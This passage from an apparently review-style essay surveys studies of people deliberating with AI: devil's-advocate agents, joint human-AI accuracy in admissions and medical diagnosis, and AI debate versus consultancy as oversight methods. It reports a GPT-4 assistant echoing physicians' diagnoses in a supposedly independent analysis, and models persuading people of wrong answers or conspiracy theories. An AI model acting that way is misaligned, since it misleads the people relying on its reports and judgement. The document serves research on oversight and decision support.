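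Of the 120 groups, 24 had no advocate. Each of the others had one of four versions, which opposed either the group's initial majority or RiskComp. Two versions posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward. The other two were interactive. They checked each message and challenged its reasoning if it offered an analysis of the case that supported the position they opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points, or half a defendant out of eight. The evidence is also weak, because the p-value was 0.047 and a standard correction for testing four advocates would require one below 0.0125. Groups with this advocate didn't become significantly better at accepting RiskComp's right answers or at rejecting its wrong ones, so it's unclear where the improvement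 came from.

Advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 couldn't argue a minority view persuasively enough, or that criticizing the group's opinion made people less willing to talk. Another possibility is that opposing RiskComp helped partly by supporting people who had already rejected its advice. Both kinds of advocate argue for the same answer when the majority agrees with RiskComp. When the majority disagrees with RiskComp, the advocate against the majority argues for RiskComp's answer, while the advocate against RiskComp backs the group. RiskComp was right about only 56% of the defendants on average, so backing the group in these cases was often helpful.

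The researchers deliberately left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of RiskComp's training data, and its predictions for them were less accurate than a coin toss. The advocates didn't reliably improve decisions about these defendants, the cases where groups most needed an objection. The interactive advocate had access to RiskComp's predictions but not to information about how RiskComp was trained.

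Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, propose giving the critic that kind of information. They criticize using language models to turn charts of SHAP contributions into smooth prose, which can make a doubtful explanation sound convincing. They want the language model to challenge the explanation instead. It might show that another method ranks the attributes differently, or that a small change to the input reverses the prediction. For the admissions model, it could object that adding 13 points for grades doesn't account for the applicant's major. An advantage of these objections is that people can check them. The paper includes sample prompts but no experiment.

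### When the objection belongs to somebody

Sometimes a member of the group already disagrees but is afraid to say so. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets this person send a private message to an AI devil's advocate, which rewords the message and posts it as its own opinion. The AI also writes counterarguments of its own, so that nobody can tell which ones came from a colleague.

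The same five researchers then tested the design in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. Each group discussed problems such as whom to promote, once without AI and once with either an ordinary AI advocate or the version that passed on private messages.

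The private channel backfired. Juniors who had it felt less safe expressing disagreement, by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, and were less satisfied with the decision. With the ordinary advocate, their sense of safety didn't change and their satisfaction rose by about 1.2 points. Only 12 juniors used each version, so these figures are rough. The problems had no right answer, and the study measured perceptions and how much people wrote. About 80% of the decisions went the way the seniors preferred.

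One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The system had made a colleague's sincere objection look automatic, and juniors then had to watch the group disregard it.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested a longer conflict between an AI and one person. In the study, 45 design students drafted improvements to a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Then 15 students reflected on their drafts alone, and 15 worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. The other 15 faced an AI that posted four objections on behalf of imagined residents and city staff, let the student respond, and then posted four more. After the AI objected that older residents might not use computers, one student changed a chatbot meant to answer every question into one that refers people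 to the city's call centre.

Students who were challenged by the AI edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 0.5 for those who reflected alone. Students given written prompts edited 1.6, which wasn't significantly different from the AI group. A page of good questions may therefore prompt much of the revision that an AI challenger does. The extra edits show that students reconsidered their work, but no independent judge rated the designs, so we don't know whether the edits improved them.

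The students could also mark ideas as closed to criticism, and 11 of the 15 did. Some used this to protect their plans to include a chatbot or other AI. Letting people steer the AI's criticism probably makes it easier to take, but it also lets them avoid the objections they may most need to hear.

### Assigned and authentic disagreement

A devil's advocate objects because that is its role. *Authentic disagreement* means that a model argues for the answer it actually predicts. In Deliberative AI, GPT-3.5 did this by defending the regression model's assessment of each applicant instead of simply opposing the participant.

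A model's disagreement is evidence that the officer may be wrong, even before anyone reads its argument. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the officer's initial judgement was wrong for 30, including 25 of the 45 on whom the model disagreed. The chance that the officer is wrong is therefore 56% when the model disagrees and 9% when it agrees, compared with 30% overall. An assigned opponent objects to all 100 judgements, so its objection alone leaves the chance at 30%.

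It also attacks 70 correct judgements, compared with 20 for the authentic model. Imagine an officer who can't tell good objections from bad and gives way to one in five:

| Opponent | Errors corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, objects to all 100 | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| Authentic, objects to 45 | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The officer benefits from the assigned opponent only if they are more than 2.3 times as likely to change their judgement when it is wrong as when it is right. This could happen, because a wrong judgement should usually be easier to argue against. But a more capable language model can also argue better against a correct judgement, so improving the opponent won't necessarily improve the decisions.

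It is therefore reasonable for people to discount an assigned objection, since it would have come anyway, and to respond only to its content. Chiang and colleagues cite research on human groups, including a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, which suggests that dissent is most effective when it comes from someone who believes it. It is less clear whether this applies to AI, because Chiang and colleagues told participants that their AI was a devil's advocate, gave it a red skull as an icon, and had no group that saw the same criticisms presented as the AI's real opinion. The senior who ignored the AI in the promotion study had a different reason, which was that it was an AI, and this would also apply to one giving its real opinion. Hiding the assignment might make the objections more persuasive, but only by misleading people about how much the objections mean.

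Authentic disagreement also has drawbacks. It reveals the model's answer, which can sway the officer as a recommendation would, and Miller wanted to avoid that. It also misses the five errors that the officer and the model share. An assigned opponent would challenge those errors, but also the 50 judgements both got right. Challenging all 55 would correct more errors than it introduced only if the officer were more than ten times as likely to give way when wrong as when right. Having two models argue opposite answers before a human judge also gives every case an opponent, but the judge hears a defence as well as an attack.

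## The case against arguing

When an admissions officer and a model disagree about whether to admit someone, one of them is right. If the model is right nine times out of ten, the university can match that accuracy by always using the model's answer. Discussion is more accurate only if the officer ends up right more than nine times out of ten, after starting out wrong in nine out of ten cases. It also takes longer. A sceptic would therefore find out which of them is usually right and let that one decide. If that is the officer, the university doesn't need the model.

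### The condition for a joint gain

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the pair beat the model because the officer rightly held out against it 12 times and wrongly only 9. The same comparison works for any pair, as long as nobody abandons an answer that both sides share. Joint accuracy beats the AI alone only if

correct human answers kept against a wrong AI > correct AI answers refused

If a discussion happens to expose an error that both sides made, that case counts on the left as well.

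Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance. Then

joint accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

which is higher than *p* when

(1 − p)(1 − o) > pu

An AI that is 90% accurate gives nine correct answers for every error. Even a person who catches every error will make the pair less accurate than the AI alone if they reject more than one in nine of its correct answers.

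In the admissions experiment, over-reliance was 47% with deliberation and 65% with ordinary explanations. Under-reliance was 32% with deliberation and 29% with ordinary explanations. The AI was right about only half the applicants. The table shows what would happen with a more accurate AI if the reliance rates stayed the same.

| AI's accuracy | Joint accuracy, deliberation | Joint accuracy, ordinary explanations | Under-reliance at which deliberation would only match the AI |
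|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 53.0% | 53% |
| 80% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 13% |
| 90% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 6% |
| 100% | 68.0% | 71.0% | 0% |

The first row is close to what the experiment measured. Deliberation's lead then shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate, and disappears when the AI is about 86% accurate. By that point the comparison hardly matters, because both arrangements are about 20 points less accurate than the AI alone. At these rates, deliberation beats the AI alone only if the AI is less than about 62% accurate.

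The time is also hard to justify. Going by the median times, discussing 1,000 applicants would take about 56 hours longer than showing ordinary explanations. If the AI is 80% accurate, the discussions would produce 12 more correct decisions, or nearly five extra hours for each one.

These figures aren't a forecast, since the bottom row has people refusing almost a third of the answers from an AI that never makes mistakes. The rates came from applicants chosen because they were hard cases, and on easier ones people would reach many of the right answers themselves. They would probably also trust a better AI more. The crossover at 86% is especially uncertain because it depends on a three-point difference in under-reliance that wasn't statistically significant. If under-reliance were the same in both groups, deliberation would do better at every AI accuracy below 100%.

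The last column is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how often people refuse good advice. It shows how little good advice a person can refuse before overruling the AI does more harm than good. As the AI gets better, the person has to be more selective about overruling it.

### Disagreements settled without discussion

A recent study of ear disease gives enough detail to check whether the condition holds. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors to classify 100 images as chronic middle ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, the doctors judged the same images with an AI's answer shown. The AI gave a label with no explanation or confidence score, so the doctors had no reasoning to argue with. The median time per image was three seconds.

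The doctors got 833 of their 1,300 judgements right without the AI and 1,171 with it, an improvement from 64% to 90%. But the AI was right about 95 of the 100 images, so they would have got 1,235 right by copying it every time.

In 499 cases, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time. The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 89% of the disagreements, while the doctors' final answers were right in 83%.

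The AI was wrong in 65 cases (five images, each seen by 13 doctors). The doctors answered correctly in at most 38 of these, but answered wrongly in about 100 cases where the AI was right. In a third of those 100 cases, the doctor had originally given the right answer, but three months later saw the AI give the same answer and chose a different one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to doctors' inconsistency over time.

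Experience evidently wasn't enough for the three professors to judge when to overrule this AI. Without the AI, they were the most accurate group, at 78.7%, against 65.0% for senior residents, but with it they reached 89.7% and the senior residents 93.8%. The professors rejected the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, and were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they did. Three professors are too few to say much about professors in general.

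The choice of images favoured the AI, because Yi and colleagues removed ambiguous ones by keeping only those on which two specialists had independently agreed. The doctors always judged the images without the AI first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

An older experiment suggests that people can also be too reluctant to revise. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions immediately. The other eight had to record their own findings first, as in most designs for deliberation, and could then revise them. They revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, which was about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed. Recording their findings first didn't take longer overall.

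The AI was 94% accurate, the radiologists who saw its predictions immediately 91%, and those who committed to an answer first 90%. These percentages overstate everyone's skill, since only 7% of the findings were present and answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%. The AI was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 18% of the findings that were present, slightly more than either group of radiologists.

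The largest dataset from hospital practice comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and highlights the suspicious area. The radiologist can look at the highlighted area but can't question the AI about it.

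Radiologists disagreed with the AI on only about 3% of scans. They agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable, or may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement didn't rise steadily with how often radiologists looked at the AI's evidence. Those who looked at about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of positive results, compared with 81% for both those who looked least and those who looked most.

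Unlike the ear study, this one has no independent record of who was right, but some patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally rejected the AI's positive result, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 65% of the later scans and both found one in 31%. Where only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, both found none in 54% of the later scans. These results are weak evidence of who was right the first time, because the percentages imply only about 26 patients in the first group and 48 in the second, and a clot could have formed between scans or dissolved with treatment.

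A hospital could also take the final decision away from the doctor without giving it entirely to the AI. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* uses a formula to combine the AI's probability with the clinician's confidence. The AI gets 70% of the weight when the clinician is junior and 50% when the clinician is senior. The combination with senior clinicians involved no discussion and was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% for those clinicians alone. But by the earlier theorem about fixed rules, such a formula can also do worse than both the clinician and the AI when their evidence overlaps in unexpected ways.

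In a keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed that AI and clinicians divide up cases instead of arguing over them. The AI would handle the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. The proposal grew out of a study in which 227 radiologists became no more accurate on average with AI help, because they gave the AI's advice too little weight. It depends on the AI being able to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

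### Conversations about the AI's reasons

Unlike in these studies, people in the loan experiment by He and colleagues could ask the AI to explain itself, and they still over-relied on it. They could ask how one feature affects creditworthiness in general, which features mattered most for a given applicant, what smallest change would reverse the prediction, what the AI would predict for a different profile, and what steps had led to its answer.

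People who explored the AI's explanations through conversation understood the AI somewhat better than those who explored the same explanations on a dashboard, but they also trusted it and relied on it more. Most measures of understanding and trust were positively correlated with reliance, so an assistant that makes an AI seem clearer may also make its mistakes more persuasive.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation helps people make better predictions. They trained a model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more bicycle rentals in high winds. Forty-two people practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They were given charts of the model's reasoning and feedback on the right answers. Some could also question a language model about the charts, while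 others had a fixed page of questions and answers. Everyone then predicted rentals for new cases without that help.

| Measure | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about how the model works, answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where it goes wrong, answered correctly | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 120.6, so people can improve on a model with obvious faults, but the conversation didn't help them do it. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this, although 42 people is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The study also had no group without any assistance. People know that fewer cyclists go out in high winds, so common sense and the feedback may have been enough to beat the model.

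Like the loan assistant, this one only explained predictions when asked, so neither experiment tested an AI that argues back.

### A second opinion for doctors

A randomised trial of medical diagnosis came closer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases adapted from real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and recommended three next steps. Specialists marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. The percentages below are therefore shares of the available points, not of patients diagnosed correctly.

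The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. The physicians used it in one of two ways:

- *AI first* (27 physicians, 108 cases). The physician pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before answering.
- *AI second* (43 physicians, 146 cases). The physician answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted in the case together with those answers. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a written synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both. The physician could discuss it further before submitting a final answer.

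In the AI-first group the synthesis was optional.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI scored significantly higher than ordinary resources, by 6.8 and 9.9 points after statistical adjustment. The overall difference between the two wasn't significant. The AI alone scored higher than both, but not significantly, and it gave only 30 answers. (The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, apparently because it uses the median.) For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, AI first scored 8.9 points higher than AI second. Average times were similar, at 631 and 688 seconds per case.

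Seeing the AI's opinion second raised the score for those practical decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. This result supports giving physicians such a system. But there's no sign that the pair did better than the AI alone, and the trial can't show that the exchange of reasons caused the improvement.

In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the case and their answers, and all 14 still changed something after reading the AI's response. The AI also left out the synthesis in 10% of that group's cases. No group saw the AI's answer without any synthesis or criticism, so the answer alone might have produced most of the benefit. The physicians in this group also got a second look at their own answers, which could have helped even without an AI.

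Everett and colleagues contrast this result with their earlier trial, which used the same cases and marking scheme. Physicians with an ordinary version of GPT-4 didn't improve significantly in that trial, even though the AI alone scored about as well as it did in the later one. The special instructions may explain the difference, but the later participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. They also had to paste in the entire case, whereas a physician who just asks a few questions may leave out details the AI needs.

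Another weakness of the AI-second arrangement was that the AI could see the physician's answers from the start, even though it was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen a physician's answers, this happened only 3% of the time.

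An AI that copies the physician's diagnoses defeats much of the purpose of a second opinion. A physician who sees their own diagnoses on the AI's list will take this as confirmation, even though the AI may only have copied them. Copying also hides disagreements that the synthesis should have brought out. The obvious remedy is for the software to save the AI's analysis before sending it the physician's answers, rather than just telling the AI to ignore them.

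*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared similar arrangements on 82 cases of rare hormonal disease. The system, PULSE, suggests diagnoses, searches the medical literature for evidence on each and revises its list. Its top diagnosis was correct in 57.3% of cases. Junior specialists working alone averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%, while the one senior specialist got 65.9%.

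Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases and then reviewed PULSE's output. Their final accuracies ranged from 47.6% to 56.1%, all above the junior specialists' unaided average and all below PULSE's. Another six doctors had the output from the start, and their accuracies ranged from 45.1% to 62.2%. The most accurate was a resident, who diagnosed four more cases correctly than PULSE did. Doctors in this second group were right where PULSE was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, and wrong where it was right in 7.3% to 24.4%.

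Doctors who committed to a diagnosis first ended up agreeing with PULSE more closely than those who saw its output immediately, the opposite of what happened in the veterinary study. The difficulty of the cases might explain this, since a junior specialist who is wrong about most of them has less reason to defend a first answer than an experienced radiologist does. But the comparison is weak, because the two PULSE groups were small and made up of different doctors. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the senior specialist with PULSE, though that doctor was the most likely to catch its mistakes and scored higher unaided than anyone else did with help.

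### The wider record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison sets a slightly high bar, because the better performer in each experiment was picked after the results were known, and its score may be partly due to chance.

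The average conceals a sharp divide. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
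| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, people are best able to correct the AI on the tasks where they least need its help.

The loss was concentrated in decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), while creating text or images showed a gain of 0.19, which wasn't significant. Adding explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, as Rajpurkar proposes. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the range of uncertainty ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether dividing the work helps.

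Later work hasn't overturned the main result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating successor from the same research group, covers 1,955 results comparing people with and without AI and finds a similar benefit of 0.53. Only 171 of those results also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better party by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap, so this doesn't show that combinations are getting worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the 2024 analysis found no detectable loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

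The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test whether being able to argue with the AI changed the outcome. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The analysis does show how such arrangements usually turn out, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects a discussion with a superior AI to beat the AI alone.

### What a person might add

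The most direct reply to the sceptics is that people have information the model lacks. An officer may know that a college marks harshly, and a doctor has met the patient. There is some evidence that people's knowledge can correct a model. PULSE sometimes wrongly attributed a raised calcium level to cancer when the cause was immobility, and it tended to give complicated explanations rather than simple ones. Some of the cases that doctors got right and PULSE got wrong followed these patterns.

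But most of these studies couldn't test whether a person's private knowledge helps, because they gave the person and the AI the same information. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial read a finished case history instead of questioning and examining a patient, and the ear doctors worked from a single still image. A doctor with the patient in the room might have more to contribute, or might still overrule the AI too often.

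Knowing different things also helps only if it leads to different mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10 cases in 100 and a person about 20. If the AI's 10 errors are among the person's 20, the person alone can't correct any of them. If none of their errors overlap, at least one of them is right in each case, and a good enough discussion could get all 100 right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out the conditions the two sets of errors must meet for a joint gain to be possible. Across several forecasting benchmarks, current models didn't meet those conditions, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

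Another reply, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that a person must take responsibility for the decision. Where the law or professional ethics requires this, the AI can't decide alone, so the fair comparison is between a person using AI and a person working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, and on that comparison the evidence strongly favours using AI. But it doesn't show that the person should argue with the AI. A doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis after reading the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, and none of these studies measured whether discussion made people better able to justify their decisions.

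The third reply is that discussion takes time now but may teach people to judge better later. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that their designs gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. If so, the average loss would be partly a result of testing beginners. The objection is reasonable, but the effects of practice are hard to interpret, because the radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's positive results in their second year had not necessarily become better judges of them.

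People who use AI also risk losing skills. Yi and colleagues warn that trainees who habitually use diagnostic AI may not develop their own judgement, though their study couldn't test this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for research on how doctors perform with AI and then without it, and appraised only nine primary studies.

To find out whether arguing teaches people anything, researchers would have to test them without the AI. One group could discuss cases with it while another saw only its answers and the correct ones, and both would then judge new cases alone. The bicycle experiment came close to this design. People lost access to the assistant before the final round, and in that round, having talked with it gave them no advantage over having read a page of written answers. Accuracy trended upward in the admissions experiment, but this doesn't show whether arguing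 taught people anything, because they had the AI throughout.

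## Whether people change their minds for good reasons

Arguing with a model improves a person's decisions only if correct arguments change their mind more often than wrong ones. Defenders of deliberation expect this because the true answer usually has better evidence. Critics expect the more persuasive side to win whether or not it is right, and a language model can argue fluently for almost anything.

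Much of the evidence each camp cites fits either view. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each person tailored counter-evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%. But the model argued only against the theories, so people may have been persuaded by the facts or just by the model's skill at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

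In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford defends persuasion by models, pointing out that those in an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election relied mostly on politeness and evidence. However, the researchers had told the models to argue that way. In a more critical paper, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that models could sway both their opponents and an audience but failed to show that they understood the quality of the arguments.

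In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An honest model with a wrong prediction can still persuade the officer to choose the wrong answer.

### One model arguing, or two

The most direct tests come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, and a person judges whether it is right. The assigned answer is right about half the time, so always believing the model would do no better than chance. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and the person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, but in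 consultancy the person has to do the refuting.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared sessions with one copy of GPT-4o to sessions with two, using 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views of the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged a claim true or false, spent three rounds with the model or models, and judged it again. The models could cite sources, and participants could question them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

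| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and wasn't statistically significant among sceptical judges. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The paper's abstract presents the 15.2 points as an improvement for mainstream judges, which could wrongly suggest that debate mainly helps people who already hold mainstream views.

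A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used questions on which people had weaker opinions. It analysed 507 people's answers about ten scientific and technological topics that most of the public knows little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one question, which avoids a weakness of the COVID-19 study, where the same people judged many claims and could have learned from one session to the next.

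Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked with a consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which wasn't a significant change. The debate result needs some caution because that group started below chance and ended only modestly above it. The two groups' final scores also differ by about 9 points, a gap that samples of this size could produce by luck.

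How people changed their answers is more informative than the totals. We can calculate from the published percentages how many wrong initial judgements people corrected in each set-up and how many right ones they changed to wrong.

| | COVID-19, debate | COVID-19, consultancy | Science, debate | Science, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong initial judgements corrected | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |
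| Right initial judgements abandoned | 15% | 31% | 11% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did in either study. It did better because more people kept answers that were already right. An opposing model seems to help mainly by protecting people from the other model's arguments, raising objections they might not have thought of. Being able to ask questions didn't protect people in the same way. In the science study, people could question the consultant, while the debate group only read a transcript, but the consultant still persuaded 18 of the 41 people who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

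Consultancy also made people more confident than they should have been. In the science study, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, compared with 58% to 68% after debate. In the COVID-19 study, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always claiming 50% confidence.

A person can also pick the winner of a debate without absorbing its reasons. To test this, Carro and colleagues gave another 89 people a debate on one question and then asked them a related one. For example, people who had read about the ban on supersonic flights had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This should be easier for anyone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed. The group got 58.4% right, almost the same as people who answered the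 debated question. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% wasn't significantly better than chance.

### Talking it over, and voting

If reading a debate between two models helps people, discussing it might help more. Carro and colleagues tested this by having people read a debate, answer again, and then enter a chat room. Some joined a group of two to four people, with a neutral coordinator. Others chatted with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partners were people or models.

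| | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, people only | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy of people discussing with models | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Confidence, people only | 66% | 71% |
| Confidence of people discussing with models | 71% | 76% |

Of the 105 people who discussed the question with models, nine switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. In the human-only groups, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Neither change in accuracy was significant. Confidence rose by about 5 points in both kinds of group, so discussion made people surer of roughly the same answers.

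Voting did better. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, after the fact, from people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With *weighted voting*, where each vote counts in proportion to the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. If one person chooses the first answer with a confidence of 90 and two choose the second with confidences of 40 and 45, the second answer wins an ordinary vote, but the first wins a weighted vote by 90 to 85.

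Weighting votes by confidence helps only if more confident people are more likely to be right. After a debate, people who reported a confidence of at least 75 got 74% right, compared with 61% for everyone. But weighting made little practical difference, with weighted voting getting 47 of the 72 groups right and ordinary voting getting 45. Weighted voting was also ahead by two groups before anyone had read a debate.

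Some of the larger gain from voting is arithmetic. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

By this calculation, when individuals are right 45% of the time, majorities are right 42.5% of the time, and when individuals are right 60% of the time, majorities are right 64.8% of the time. A 15-point gain for individuals thus produces a 22-point gain for majorities, even though nobody has become a better judge of arguments. The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points and their majorities by 19. The method still has a practical advantage, since people who vote without meeting can't talk one another out of a right answer.

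That danger did appear in panels made up only of language models. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false belief about a topic and had them discuss a debate. In panels of three, outnumbered models gave way 25.8% of the time when they held the right answer and 17.7% when they held the wrong one, though the difference wasn't significant. In panels that mixed several models with varied personas, the difference was reversed, at 18.7% for right answers and 25.8% for wrong ones. An admissions committee whose members all think alike might show the same tendency, but the people in this study didn't provide evidence of it.

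### Arguing back less against an AI

The people who met a consultant could have challenged it but often didn't succeed. One reason may be that people don't bother to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, published that year in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. It introduced itself to some as a person and to others as an AI.

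People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often than those who thought they were talking to a person. They also used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were persuaded more.

Tomaino and Jung's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's mind is hard to change, so arguing with one seems pointless. They add that arguing back strengthens a person's existing opinion, because each reply requires another reason for it. An officer who thinks a colleague wrote "the grades are excellent" might answer that the college marks generously, then that the courses were easy, and become surer that the applicant should be rejected. If the officer thought an AI wrote it, they might consider the point without arguing.

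Three variations support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer. A general tendency to trust machines should have given the AI the same advantage in that case, so this result counts against that explanation. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

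Other researchers have found different reactions to AI, and not all of them fit:

- Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who found people more open to opposing policy positions when they came from an AI. Tormala's explanation is that people think an AI is well informed and isn't trying to persuade them.
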